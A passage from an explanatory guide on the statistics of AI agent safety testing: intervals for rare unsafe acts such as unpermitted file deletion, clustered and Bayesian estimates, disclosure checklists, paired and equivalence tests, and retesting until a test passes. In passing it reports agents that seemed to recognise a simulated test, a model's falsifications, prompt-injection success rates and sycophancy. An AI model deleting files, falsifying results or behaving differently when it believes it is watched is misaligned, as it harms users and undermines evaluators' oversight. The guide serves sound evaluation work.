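where σ is the standard deviation of the score between passes, Δ is the true difference, and 2.8 again stands for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. With their median σ of 1.5 points, a difference of 2 points takes about 9 passes per agent and a difference of 1 point takes 36. On a benchmark of 500 tasks that means 4,500 and 18,000 runs for each agent.

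Telling two agents apart can take many runs when their performance is close. On the flight-delay task, a similar approximation gives 39 to 113 runs per agent for the differences that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka observed. They advise that a few attempts are enough to pick a good result, provided someone first rejects any that break the rules, but not enough to rank the agents.

For the deletion test, suppose a riskier agent differs only in having more of the 54% scenarios. Its within-scenario variance is then larger, so the formula has to use the average of the two agents' variances. Telling a true rate of 4% from one of 7% takes three passes per agent (600 runs each), and telling 4% from 5% takes 17 passes (3,400 runs each). The two teams have one pass each, which would miss a real 3-point difference more often than the usual standard allows.

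These numbers, like those of Bjarnason and colleagues, apply only to the scenarios tested. An agent that is safer on these 200 scenarios may be no safer on another 200, and more runs of the same set will not reveal whether it is.

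## Reporting a safety score with its uncertainty

If the first deletion team publishes only "4%", a reader can't tell what the team counted as a deletion, which set-up it tested, or how far the true rate might be from 4%. The team has to define the quantity, state the test conditions and give an interval for the true rate.

A pass rate on a safety test can count failures that aren't unsafe. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two agents by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. The tasks involved fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the main score was a pass rate. An agent failed a harmless task if it obeyed a malicious instruction planted in a file or if it refused the task. On underspecified tasks, it also failed if it couldn't operate the tools. The better agent's average pass rate of about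 46% therefore doesn't mean that it acted unsafely in the other 54%.

The team also has to say whether the rate describes these 200 scenarios or situations like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

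### An interval for eight deletions

The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 8 deletions in 200 runs, this gives 1.3% to 6.7%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a symmetric bell curve. Miller recommends this interval for evaluations in general, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

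Small counts don't follow that curve well, since they can't go below zero but can go far above their average. The formula also calculates the standard error from the measured rate, so a team that happens to see few deletions gets an interval that is too narrow as well as too low. With one to three deletions in 200 runs, the interval extends below zero, and with none, it runs from 0% to 0%. If the true rate were 1%, about 13% of teams would see no deletions in 200 independent runs.

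The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each possible true rate p. It contains every p for which the measured rate p̂ is within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 deletions in 200 runs, the interval is (0.0496 ± 0.0288) / 1.0192, or 2.0% to 7.7%. If the true rate were 2.0%, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage points, and the measured 4% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. If the true rate were 7.7%, the standard error would be 1.9 percentage points, and 4% would be 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval extends further above 4% than below it because the standard error is larger at the higher rate.

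Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tests with known true rates, spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to 95%. The shortfall is larger for rare events. With a true rate of 1% and 200 runs, the usual interval would contain the true rate 86.5% of the time and the Wilson interval 94.8%.

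For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of runs. With 100 successes in 200 tasks, the usual formula and Wilson's both give 43.1% to 56.9%, so Miller's advice does no harm. *InfraBench* flagged 3 destructive file operations in 515 trials. Even if all the trials were independent, the usual formula would give −0.1% to 1.2% and Wilson's would give 0.2% to 1.7%. Since the Wilson interval needs no extra data, a safety team may as well always use it.

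### No deletions in 300 runs

Suppose a team sees no deletions in 300 independent runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The team can report a 95% upper bound of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. This bound is one-sided, and the two-sided 95% Wilson interval has a higher upper limit of 1.3%. The team should state which one it used.

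If the 300 runs are ten repeats of 30 scenarios, the bound depends on what the team wants to claim.

- For the average over these 30 scenarios, the bound is still 1%. Differences between the scenarios can only make 300 clean runs less likely for a given average.
- For any one of the 30 scenarios, there are only ten runs, and the bound is 26%.
- For new scenarios of the same kind, the bound can be as weak as 9.5%. If the agent either always or never deletes files in a given scenario, nine of the ten repeats add no information. The team then has 30 independent observations, and (1 − 0.095)³⁰ is 5%.

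Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests that 20 to 50 tasks are enough to start with, because early changes to an agent usually have large effects. That is sensible advice for product development, but if an agent runs 50 scenarios once each and never commits a rare unsafe act, the true rate of that act could still be as high as 5.8% (one-sided 95% upper bound).

### When runs resemble one another

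A clustered standard error allows for results that tend to agree, such as repeats of one scenario or scenarios built from one template. Each such group is a cluster. For result i in cluster c, with overall average s̄ and n results in total, it is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ (sᵢ,c − s̄) )² )

The calculation sums the deviations from the overall average within each cluster, then squares each sum. If the results in a cluster agree, their deviations accumulate and the standard error grows, but if they don't, the deviations largely cancel.

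Suppose the team built its 200 scenarios from 40 templates, five from each. If the eight deletions all came from two templates, four from each, the clustered standard error is 2.8 points, twice the simple standard error of 1.4. If they came from eight different templates, it is 1.3 points. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. He recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, computes these standard errors from a table of individual results.

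The team can compute an interval with a common approximation from survey statistics. Dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by the squared standard error gives the effective number of independent runs, which replaces the actual number of runs in the Wilson formula. When all the deletions occur in two templates, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 51 independent runs, and the interval widens to 1.1% to 13.4%.

Clustered errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Didenko and colleagues' review of methods cites a minimum of about 50 clusters, so thirty scenarios are too few by that standard. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the formula performed poorly in small simulated tests. If no run contains a deletion, the clustered error is zero, just like the simple one.

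A Bayesian hierarchical model can handle both cases. The version that Bowyer and colleagues use to simulate clustered tests has three levels.

1. The agent has an overall rate θ. Before the test, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
2. Each scenario has its own rate, drawn from a distribution centred on θ. A further number, d, controls how similar the scenarios are.
3. Each run is safe or unsafe at random, according to its scenario's rate.

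The software weights each combination of θ and d by how well it explains the results. The output is a credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. With this model and its original assumption about d, ten clean runs in each of 30 scenarios give a one-sided upper bound of about 6% for new scenarios. This bound is between the 1% for fully independent runs and the 9.5% for the worst case. But clean runs contain almost no information about how similar the scenarios are, so the 6% depends heavily on the assumption about d. A team that uses such a model should publish its assumptions and show the result under at least one alternative.

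The UK's AISI developed a more general framework called HiBayES for tests with nested groups of tasks, even when there are 20 or fewer data points. NIST recommends related models. In its analysis of 22 language models, these gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions, only some of which evaluators can check against the data.

### From one run to fifty

An agent that deletes files in 2% of runs has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of doing so at least once in 50 independent runs. The first team's interval extends from about 2% to 7.7%, and at 7.7% the chance rises to 98%.

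This calculation assumes that each run is a new scenario drawn from the same mix as the test. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent deletes files in 54% of runs in 15 of the 200 scenarios and never in the others. A user who gives it 50 different tasks from this mix has an 87% chance of losing files at least once. If the user instead repeats one task 50 times, there is a 7.5% chance that the task is a risky one, in which case they will almost certainly lose files.

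If a single failure does lasting harm and people will run the agent often, the team should report the chance of at least one failure, along with the number of runs and whether they are different tasks or repeats of the same task. A figure for the worst scenario is more useful when someone, such as an attacker or a company that uses the agent for only one job, can choose the situation.

The highest rate observed in any scenario tends to overestimate the true worst-case rate. Suppose all 200 scenarios have a true deletion rate of 4% and the team runs each one five times. There is a 95% chance that at least one scenario will show deletions in two or more runs, an apparent rate of at least 40%. To correct for this, the team can take the worst scenario from the main test, run it again perhaps 20 times, and report only the new runs.

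Failures also differ in severity. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that reports should include worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity, because an average counts a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted production database equally. A report on deletions could count recoverable and permanent losses separately. The Princeton researchers also ran 14 leading models five times per task and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

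### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval doesn't account for bias that affects every run of the test in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, are broken. Some reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones. The best models scored 80.3%, and the usual formula gives that score a margin of about 3 points either way, which doesn't account for the broken tasks. A safety test has the same weakness if, for example, its judge looks only for delete commands and misses files that the agent overwrites.

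A provider's update can change the rate after the test ends, and the scenarios may not resemble real use. Seah and colleagues found English-language runs in which agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, at least two for one agent and five for the other. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and repeating the test would not reveal that difference.

Adding an allowance for infrastructure to the error bar can mislead readers. Suppose the agent deletes files in 4% of runs with the memory that users have and in 2% under a tight limit, which stops some runs early. Treating the 2-point gap as random error and combining it with a standard error of 1.09 points gives √(1.09² + 2²), or 2.3 points. The interval would then run from below zero to 8.5%, even though the tight limit lowered the rate and so gives no reason to raise the upper end. The wider interval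 also hides the fact that users can find out which memory setting they have.

It is better to report each configuration on its own line, with its own confidence interval, and then give the range of the measured rates. The headline rate should come from the configuration closest to real use. The range depends on which configurations the team chose, and other choices could widen it, so it is not a confidence interval. If the team sampled conditions at random, for example by testing the same service on several ordinary days, it can include the variation between them in the error bar using the variance formula given earlier.

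### What official guidance covers

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most detailed official guidance and includes the UK and US institutes' views. It recommends reporting standard errors or intervals and using worst-case statistics for risk. It tells evaluators to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version and settings. It also warns that outputs vary at temperature 0 and that providers may serve a degraded model. It formally excludes tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, and a deletion test is both, but the Network says many of its practices also apply to agents.

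NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 that covers agent systems as well as models. According to the Princeton comment, the draft distinguishes variation within test items from variation between them. It suggests publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want it to also require reporting the variance across runs and warn against claiming reliability from a single run.

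AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This could save many runs, but a stopping rule can fail on rare events. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a scenario with no deletions in five runs, so a rule based on it would stop testing that scenario while the team still knows little about its deletion rate. A team that stops early should publish its stopping rule.

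In the fraud and leakage part of the joint exercise, each agent attempted 156 tasks per language once. Seah and colleagues point out that a difference of 2 percentage points is only about three tasks, and suggest that rates for each type of risk are more informative than one overall rate. If the tasks were independent, a 46% pass rate would have an interval of about 8 points on either side. In the cybersecurity part, agents attempted each task ten times, and the institutes analysed the results with HiBayES. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This finding applies to average success at hacking tasks, not to rare unsafe acts.

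### What developers publish

Published results often omit settings needed to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) collected about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

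The system cards that developers publish with new models contain much more detail, but readers still have to check what each number means. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt-injection attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario. These attacks hide instructions in text that the agent reads. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. The agent is far safer if 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded.

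Raw counts let readers compute an interval. Apollo Research found 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs of GPT-6 Astra, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.11% to 0.27%. All 10,000 runs used one simulated task, so this narrow interval applies only to that task.

Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have different safeguards, so readers of Anthropic's September 2026 card need to know which of the two produced each score.

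### A disclosure checklist with a specimen

Reuel and colleagues object that checklists burden evaluators and that few people fill them in. They prefer records that software assembles from existing logs and that remain useful when incomplete. Evaluation software can fill in most of the rows below automatically, but a person still has to define the unsafe act, choose the interval and state the limits of the test.

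The specimen is invented and describes a larger version of the deletion test, with five runs of each scenario and the same variances as in the earlier examples.

| Item to disclose | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of runs in which the agent deletes a protected file without permission |
| Judge | A program compares the disk before and after; two people checked 100 trajectories and agreed with every label |
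| Scenarios and runs | 200 separately written scenarios, five runs each, 1,000 valid runs |
| Agent | Dated model version, confirmed in every response; scaffold version and system prompt attached |
| Sampling | Temperature not adjustable; reasoning effort set to high |
| Serving and caches | Provider's own API, standard tier; prompt caching on, saved responses off |
| Retrieval | Saved copy of the deployed approximate index; search settings attached |
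| Sandbox | Same memory and time limits as users; recorded web pages |
| Dates and canary results | One full pass on each of five days in November 2026; no confirmed alarm |
| Invalid runs | 14 API failures, all replaced; none missing |
| Result | 40 deletions (4.0%), in 15 of the 200 scenarios |
| 95% interval, these scenarios | 3.2% to 4.9% |
| 95% interval, new scenarios of this kind | 2.4% to 6.7% |
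| Worst scenario | 11 deletions in 20 fresh runs (55%; interval 34% to 74%) |
| At least one deletion in 50 different tasks | 87% (interval 70% to 97%) |
| Other configurations, 1,000 runs each | 3.1% with exact search; 2.2% with a tight memory limit |
| Not tested | Other languages, sessions longer than an hour, later model versions |
| Available to a second team | All trajectories, sandbox images and judge code; canary prompts in confidence |

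Both intervals use the Wilson formula with an effective number of runs. They give different answers under the "release below 5%" rule, so the report should state the conclusion in words. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) raises the possibility that people ignore uncertainty even when the intervals are right. A summary for the decision-maker could read: "The agent deleted files without permission in 4.0% of runs. On these 200 scenarios, its rate is probably below 5%. In similar situations it could be as high as 6.7%, so this test does not show that the agent meets the release rule."

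## Judging whether two scores really differ

The second team found deletions in 14 of its 200 runs (7%), and the first team found them in 8 (4%). The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the 3-point gap runs from about −1.5 to 7.5. The two set-ups could be equally risky, or the second could be much worse.

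Both teams ran the same 200 scenarios, so they can also use a paired test, which compares their labels scenario by scenario.

| | Second team: safe | Second team: deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First team: safe | 182 | 10 |
| First team: deletion | 4 | 4 |

McNemar's test uses only the 14 scenarios whose labels differ. If the set-ups are equally risky, each of these is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 is

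p = 2 × (1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 0.18

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 heads in 14 tosses. The paired 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of the test, which checks only whether the second system is worse. Its p-value here would be 0.09, but a team may use this version only if they chose the direction before seeing the scores.

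Paired tests require records that link each scenario's results across conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had to use unpaired tests because its records lacked these links.

### What a p-value of 0.18 leaves open

Neither test shows that the set-ups are the same. When 7% of labels change, a paired test with 200 scenarios usually detects a difference only if it is at least 5.2 points (2.8 × √(0.07/200)), well above the observed gap. A significant result wouldn't identify the cause, since a new model version and a faulty judge can produce the same table.

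McNemar's test also doesn't measure how many labels changed in total. Kübler and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 25,000 benchmark questions, then repeated the run, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Answers that switched between right and wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Different serving program | 2.8% | +0.08 |
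| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100 | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| 8-bit version of the model | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 9.0% | −0.79 |

Of these changes, only the 8-bit KV cache significantly lowered accuracy, although the 8-bit model changed almost as many answers. Kübler and colleagues therefore argue that a high flip rate doesn't prove a model got worse. But the plain rerun shows how many flips to expect when nothing changes. With the variances assumed earlier, two passes by the same agent would disagree on about 7 of the 200 deletion scenarios. If a rerun confirmed that figure, 14 disagreements would suggest a real difference between the set-ups, even though their rates can't be told apart.

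### Showing that two scores are close enough

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two systems differ by at least a stated margin and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within the margin. If the two teams had agreed on a margin of 2 points, their paired 90% interval of −0.1 to 6.1 would show neither a difference nor equivalence.

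Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of paired items such a test needs:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of items whose labels differ and m is the margin. For d = 0.07 and m = 0.02, n is 1,082. Singh intends this sample size to give an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, but the actual chance is only 60% because the interval can extend past either end of the margin. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises n to about 1,500. If the claim covers only the 200 existing scenarios, and all 14 changes were noise between runs, each team could instead run each of its scenarios eight times. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed.

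The teams have to choose the margin before they see the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin derived from the results can only rule out larger effects. The deletion teams may report evidence against an increase of more than 6.1 points, but they may not claim that the set-ups are "equivalent within 6.1 points".

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. A scaffold that alternates reasoning with tool calls lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points (p = 0.017), which was within the preregistered margin of 2 points. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, used a margin of 10 points. That may suit puzzle scores, but under the same margin, file-deletion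 rates of 4% and 13% would count as equivalent.

Even a convincing equivalence result applies only to the average score. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated an equivalence margin in advance.

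### Checks that need no new runs

To find out why their scores differ, the teams should first compare their configurations row by row using the disclosure checklist. They should then exchange trajectories and have each judge label both sets. If the second team's judge finds 14 deletions in the first team's runs, the gap comes from a difference between the judges.

Different scoring rules can produce very different results. Singh changed only the rule that extracts a final answer from a model's text, and one mathematics score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Gringras read the raw responses next to their scores and found that a faulty text-matching rule had created a false gap of 48 points. The teams should compare the judges' labels case by case, because two judges' labels can differ on many runs even when their overall rates match.

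Replay can then test the scaffold and the sandbox without new sampling. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that saves the trajectory and the configuration for this kind of replay. The second team can feed the first team's recorded responses and tool results into its own scaffold, which should build the same requests. A mismatch could expose a different system prompt or a different way of summarizing the history.

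The second team can also run the recorded commands in a disposable copy of its own sandbox and compare the results. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) first masks timestamps, temporary paths, process numbers and similar values, because harmless differences would otherwise make meaningful ones hard to find.

### Finding the step that mattered

The first token where two trajectories differ is rarely useful, since they usually diverge almost immediately. For coding agents, *SWE-Trail* (2026) looks for the first difference that changes the agent's working hypothesis, the files it considers, its edits, checks, recovery from errors or decision to stop. It ignores changes in wording, harmless reordering and equivalent ways of reading the same file. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a tool that aligns two trajectories and marks the stretches where their actions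 differ.

Such a difference is only a possible cause. *VERSE* (2026) found that reading a trajectory identifies the kind of failure much more reliably than the step that caused it. To find the step, evaluators need to restart the agent from several points in the run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* saves the container every few steps and runs several continuations from each saved point to estimate the chance of success from there. If the estimates at two neighbouring points differ by at least 0.25, it tests the step midway between them and repeats this until it has narrowed the drop to one step.

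The deletion team could measure the chance of a deletion in the same way. If the agent deletes the backups in 2 of 20 continuations from turn 4 and in 15 of 20 from turn 8, the team would try turn 6 next. It might find that the risk jumps after a search fails to return the backup policy.

Gringras used logs to trace the cause of a 7.3-point drop in average safety scores under a scaffold that split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate model calls, and combined the answers. Half of the 150 logged questions contained recognisable answer options, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to the separate calls did. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of five models and none of it for Llama 4. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from the scaffold altering the test questions. The restored version also told the model to consider the options, so the experiment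 can't separate the effect of the options from that of the instruction.

### Swapping one layer at a time

Evaluators can find a possible cause in the logs, but they need new runs to confirm it. The layers to test are the scaffold, the index, the server, the model version and the judge, plus the sandbox if the replay showed a mismatch.

1. Rerun both set-ups unchanged, with at least three passes each. If the gap disappears, there may be nothing to explain.
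2. Replace one layer of the second team's set-up with the first team's version. Run the same number of passes, interleaved with the unchanged set-up. For the judge, relabelling the stored trajectories is enough.
3. Restore that layer and replace the next one.
4. Repeat the important swaps in the opposite direction, by putting the second team's layer into the first team's set-up.

Comparing two setups with a single run per scenario can easily mislead. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold on 15 customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's score moved by as much as four tasks. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same configuration changed its score from 11 tasks to 13. A team that had switched scaffolds between those two runs might have credited the new scaffold with the improvement.

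Chance alone can also change the number of deletions between passes. Suppose the second team's agent deletes files in 54% of runs in 26 of the 200 scenarios and never in the others, averaging 14 deletions per pass. The team runs one pass with each index and finds five fewer deletions with the new one. If the index has no effect, a drop at least this large still happens about 11% of the time. If the team tests five layers that have no effect this way, each with its own control pass, it has a 43% chance of blaming at least one.

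The team should therefore also correct for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends this for tests of several models. With five layers, a simple correction is to require p below 0.01 for each. Detecting the full 3-point gap then takes four passes per set-up instead of three. Detecting a layer that explains only half the gap takes about ten, even without the correction.

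### When two layers act together

Swapping one layer at a time can give contradictory answers if the effect of one layer depends on another. For example, the second team's index might miss the backup policy on the first search but find it on a reworded one, while only the first team's scaffold tells the agent to search again before deleting anything.

| Deletion rate | First team's index | Second team's index |
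|---|---|---|
| First team's scaffold | 4% | 4% |
| Second team's scaffold | 4% | 7% |

The extra deletions occur only when the weaker index is combined with the scaffold that lacks the reminder. Replacing either layer in the second team's set-up therefore removes the whole gap, so each looks like the only cause, while replacing either one in the first team's set-up changes nothing. The team has to run all four combinations to see that the deletions require both layers. Measuring such an interaction takes about twice as many passes per combination as measuring a simple difference of the same size.

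Such interactions are common in the available data. The question-splitting scaffold in Gringras's study made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Averaged over all models with data, the change was only 0.4 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that, on agent leaderboards, how well a model or scaffold suits a particular task explains more of the variation than its overall quality does.

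Testing every combination of five layers, with two versions of each, would take 32 set-ups. Teams can instead test combinations only for pairs of layers that affect the same decision, and for pairs where swaps in opposite directions give inconsistent results or the separate effects don't add up to the gap between the two scores.

### When only the resample changes

A conclusion can change even if nobody runs the agent again. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) checked how much of one of his own rankings would hold up. He had asked eight open-weight models to list the rules, conditions and other parts of prompts, repeating each request two to five times. He then ranked the models by how well each model's repeated lists agreed, from 0 for no shared items to 1 for identical sets.

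He then resampled the prompts 10,000 times with replacement, each time scoring every model on the same resample and sorting the table again. About 4% of the resamples were unusable because they contained no prompt that the first-ranked model had completed.

| Original rank | Model | Prompts | Agreement | Resamples in which it kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax M2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
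| 2 | Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 3 | Mistral Large 3 | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| 4 | Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
| 5 | gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 6 | MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| 7 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| 8 | gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

The ranking reliably identifies the worst model but not the best. Keeping an exact rank is a strict criterion, since moving by even one place counts as a change. But some conclusions also depended on choices Sarkar made but did not record. He had measured some prompts more than once, and using a different, equally reasonable rule for which measurement to keep changed four of the eight rows and lowered the share of perfectly repeatable results from 28% to 20%.

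Of the seven claims and assumptions he examined, only one, that gpt-oss-120b was the least consistent model, remained strongly supported. He withdrew a claim that two model families were inaccessible, because a 60-second time limit in his own software most likely made them appear so. The study can't be repeated in full because the provider retired four of the eight models within ten weeks.

This is one small study of an unusual task, so its "one in seven" figure can't be generalized to other evaluations, but the method is easy to apply to them. If the first deletion team resampled its 200 scenarios, its rate would stay below 5% in 72% of resamples, while the second team's rate would stay at 5% or above in 90%. The first team's "release" verdict is therefore less stable than the second team's verdict.

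### Rerunning a test until it passes

Suppose an agent's true deletion rate is 7%, and it can be released only if its measured rate is below 5%. In a test of 200 runs, it passes with nine deletions or fewer. A developer who repeats every failed test and reports only the pass will eventually succeed. The table gives the chance of at least one pass, first if every run has an independent 7% risk, and then if the agent deletes files in 54% of runs in the same 26 scenarios.

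| Tests allowed | Independent 7% risk in every run | Same 26 risky scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4% |
| 5 | 41% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 31% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |

Pooling the results removes the advantage. Over ten tests with independent runs, the combined rate has less than a 0.1% chance of falling below 5%.

This can happen without cheating, because a developer may sincerely suspect a server fault after each failure and never question a pass. AI leaderboards have a similar problem when a company privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points, from a base of 1,200.

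Drug manufacturers call the practice "testing into compliance", which BioPharm International describes as testing a batch until one sample meets the specification, then accepting the batch on that result. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), tells laboratories not to blame a failed result on laboratory error unless an investigation clearly establishes that error. It also says analysts shouldn't finish a test they already expect to invalidate just to see the result.

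An AI developer can adopt the same rule, but should look for faults just as carefully after a pass. If it investigates only failures, it will discard failing results from faulty tests and keep passing ones.

The main safeguard is to fix the number of runs, the decision rule and the grounds for voiding the test before it starts. The developer should register this plan with someone outside the team and report every test it starts. The plan must also cover any option to stop early. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes dividing the permitted error among the planned checks. With a total of 5%, for example, two early checks could use 1% each and the final one 3%.

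A stricter decision rule also helps. The developer could require the one-sided 95% upper bound on the deletion rate to be below 5%, which allows at most four deletions in 200 independent runs. An agent with a true rate of 7% would then have a 0.1% chance of passing a single test and less than a 3% chance of passing at least one of 20. But an agent with a true rate of 4% would pass only about 10% of the time, so the developer needs far more than 200 runs to give a safe agent a fair chance of passing.

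A developer that changes the agent after a failure has a good reason to test it again. The retest should use new scenarios, because the change may fix only the ones the agent failed. The developer should also publish the earlier failure alongside the new result.
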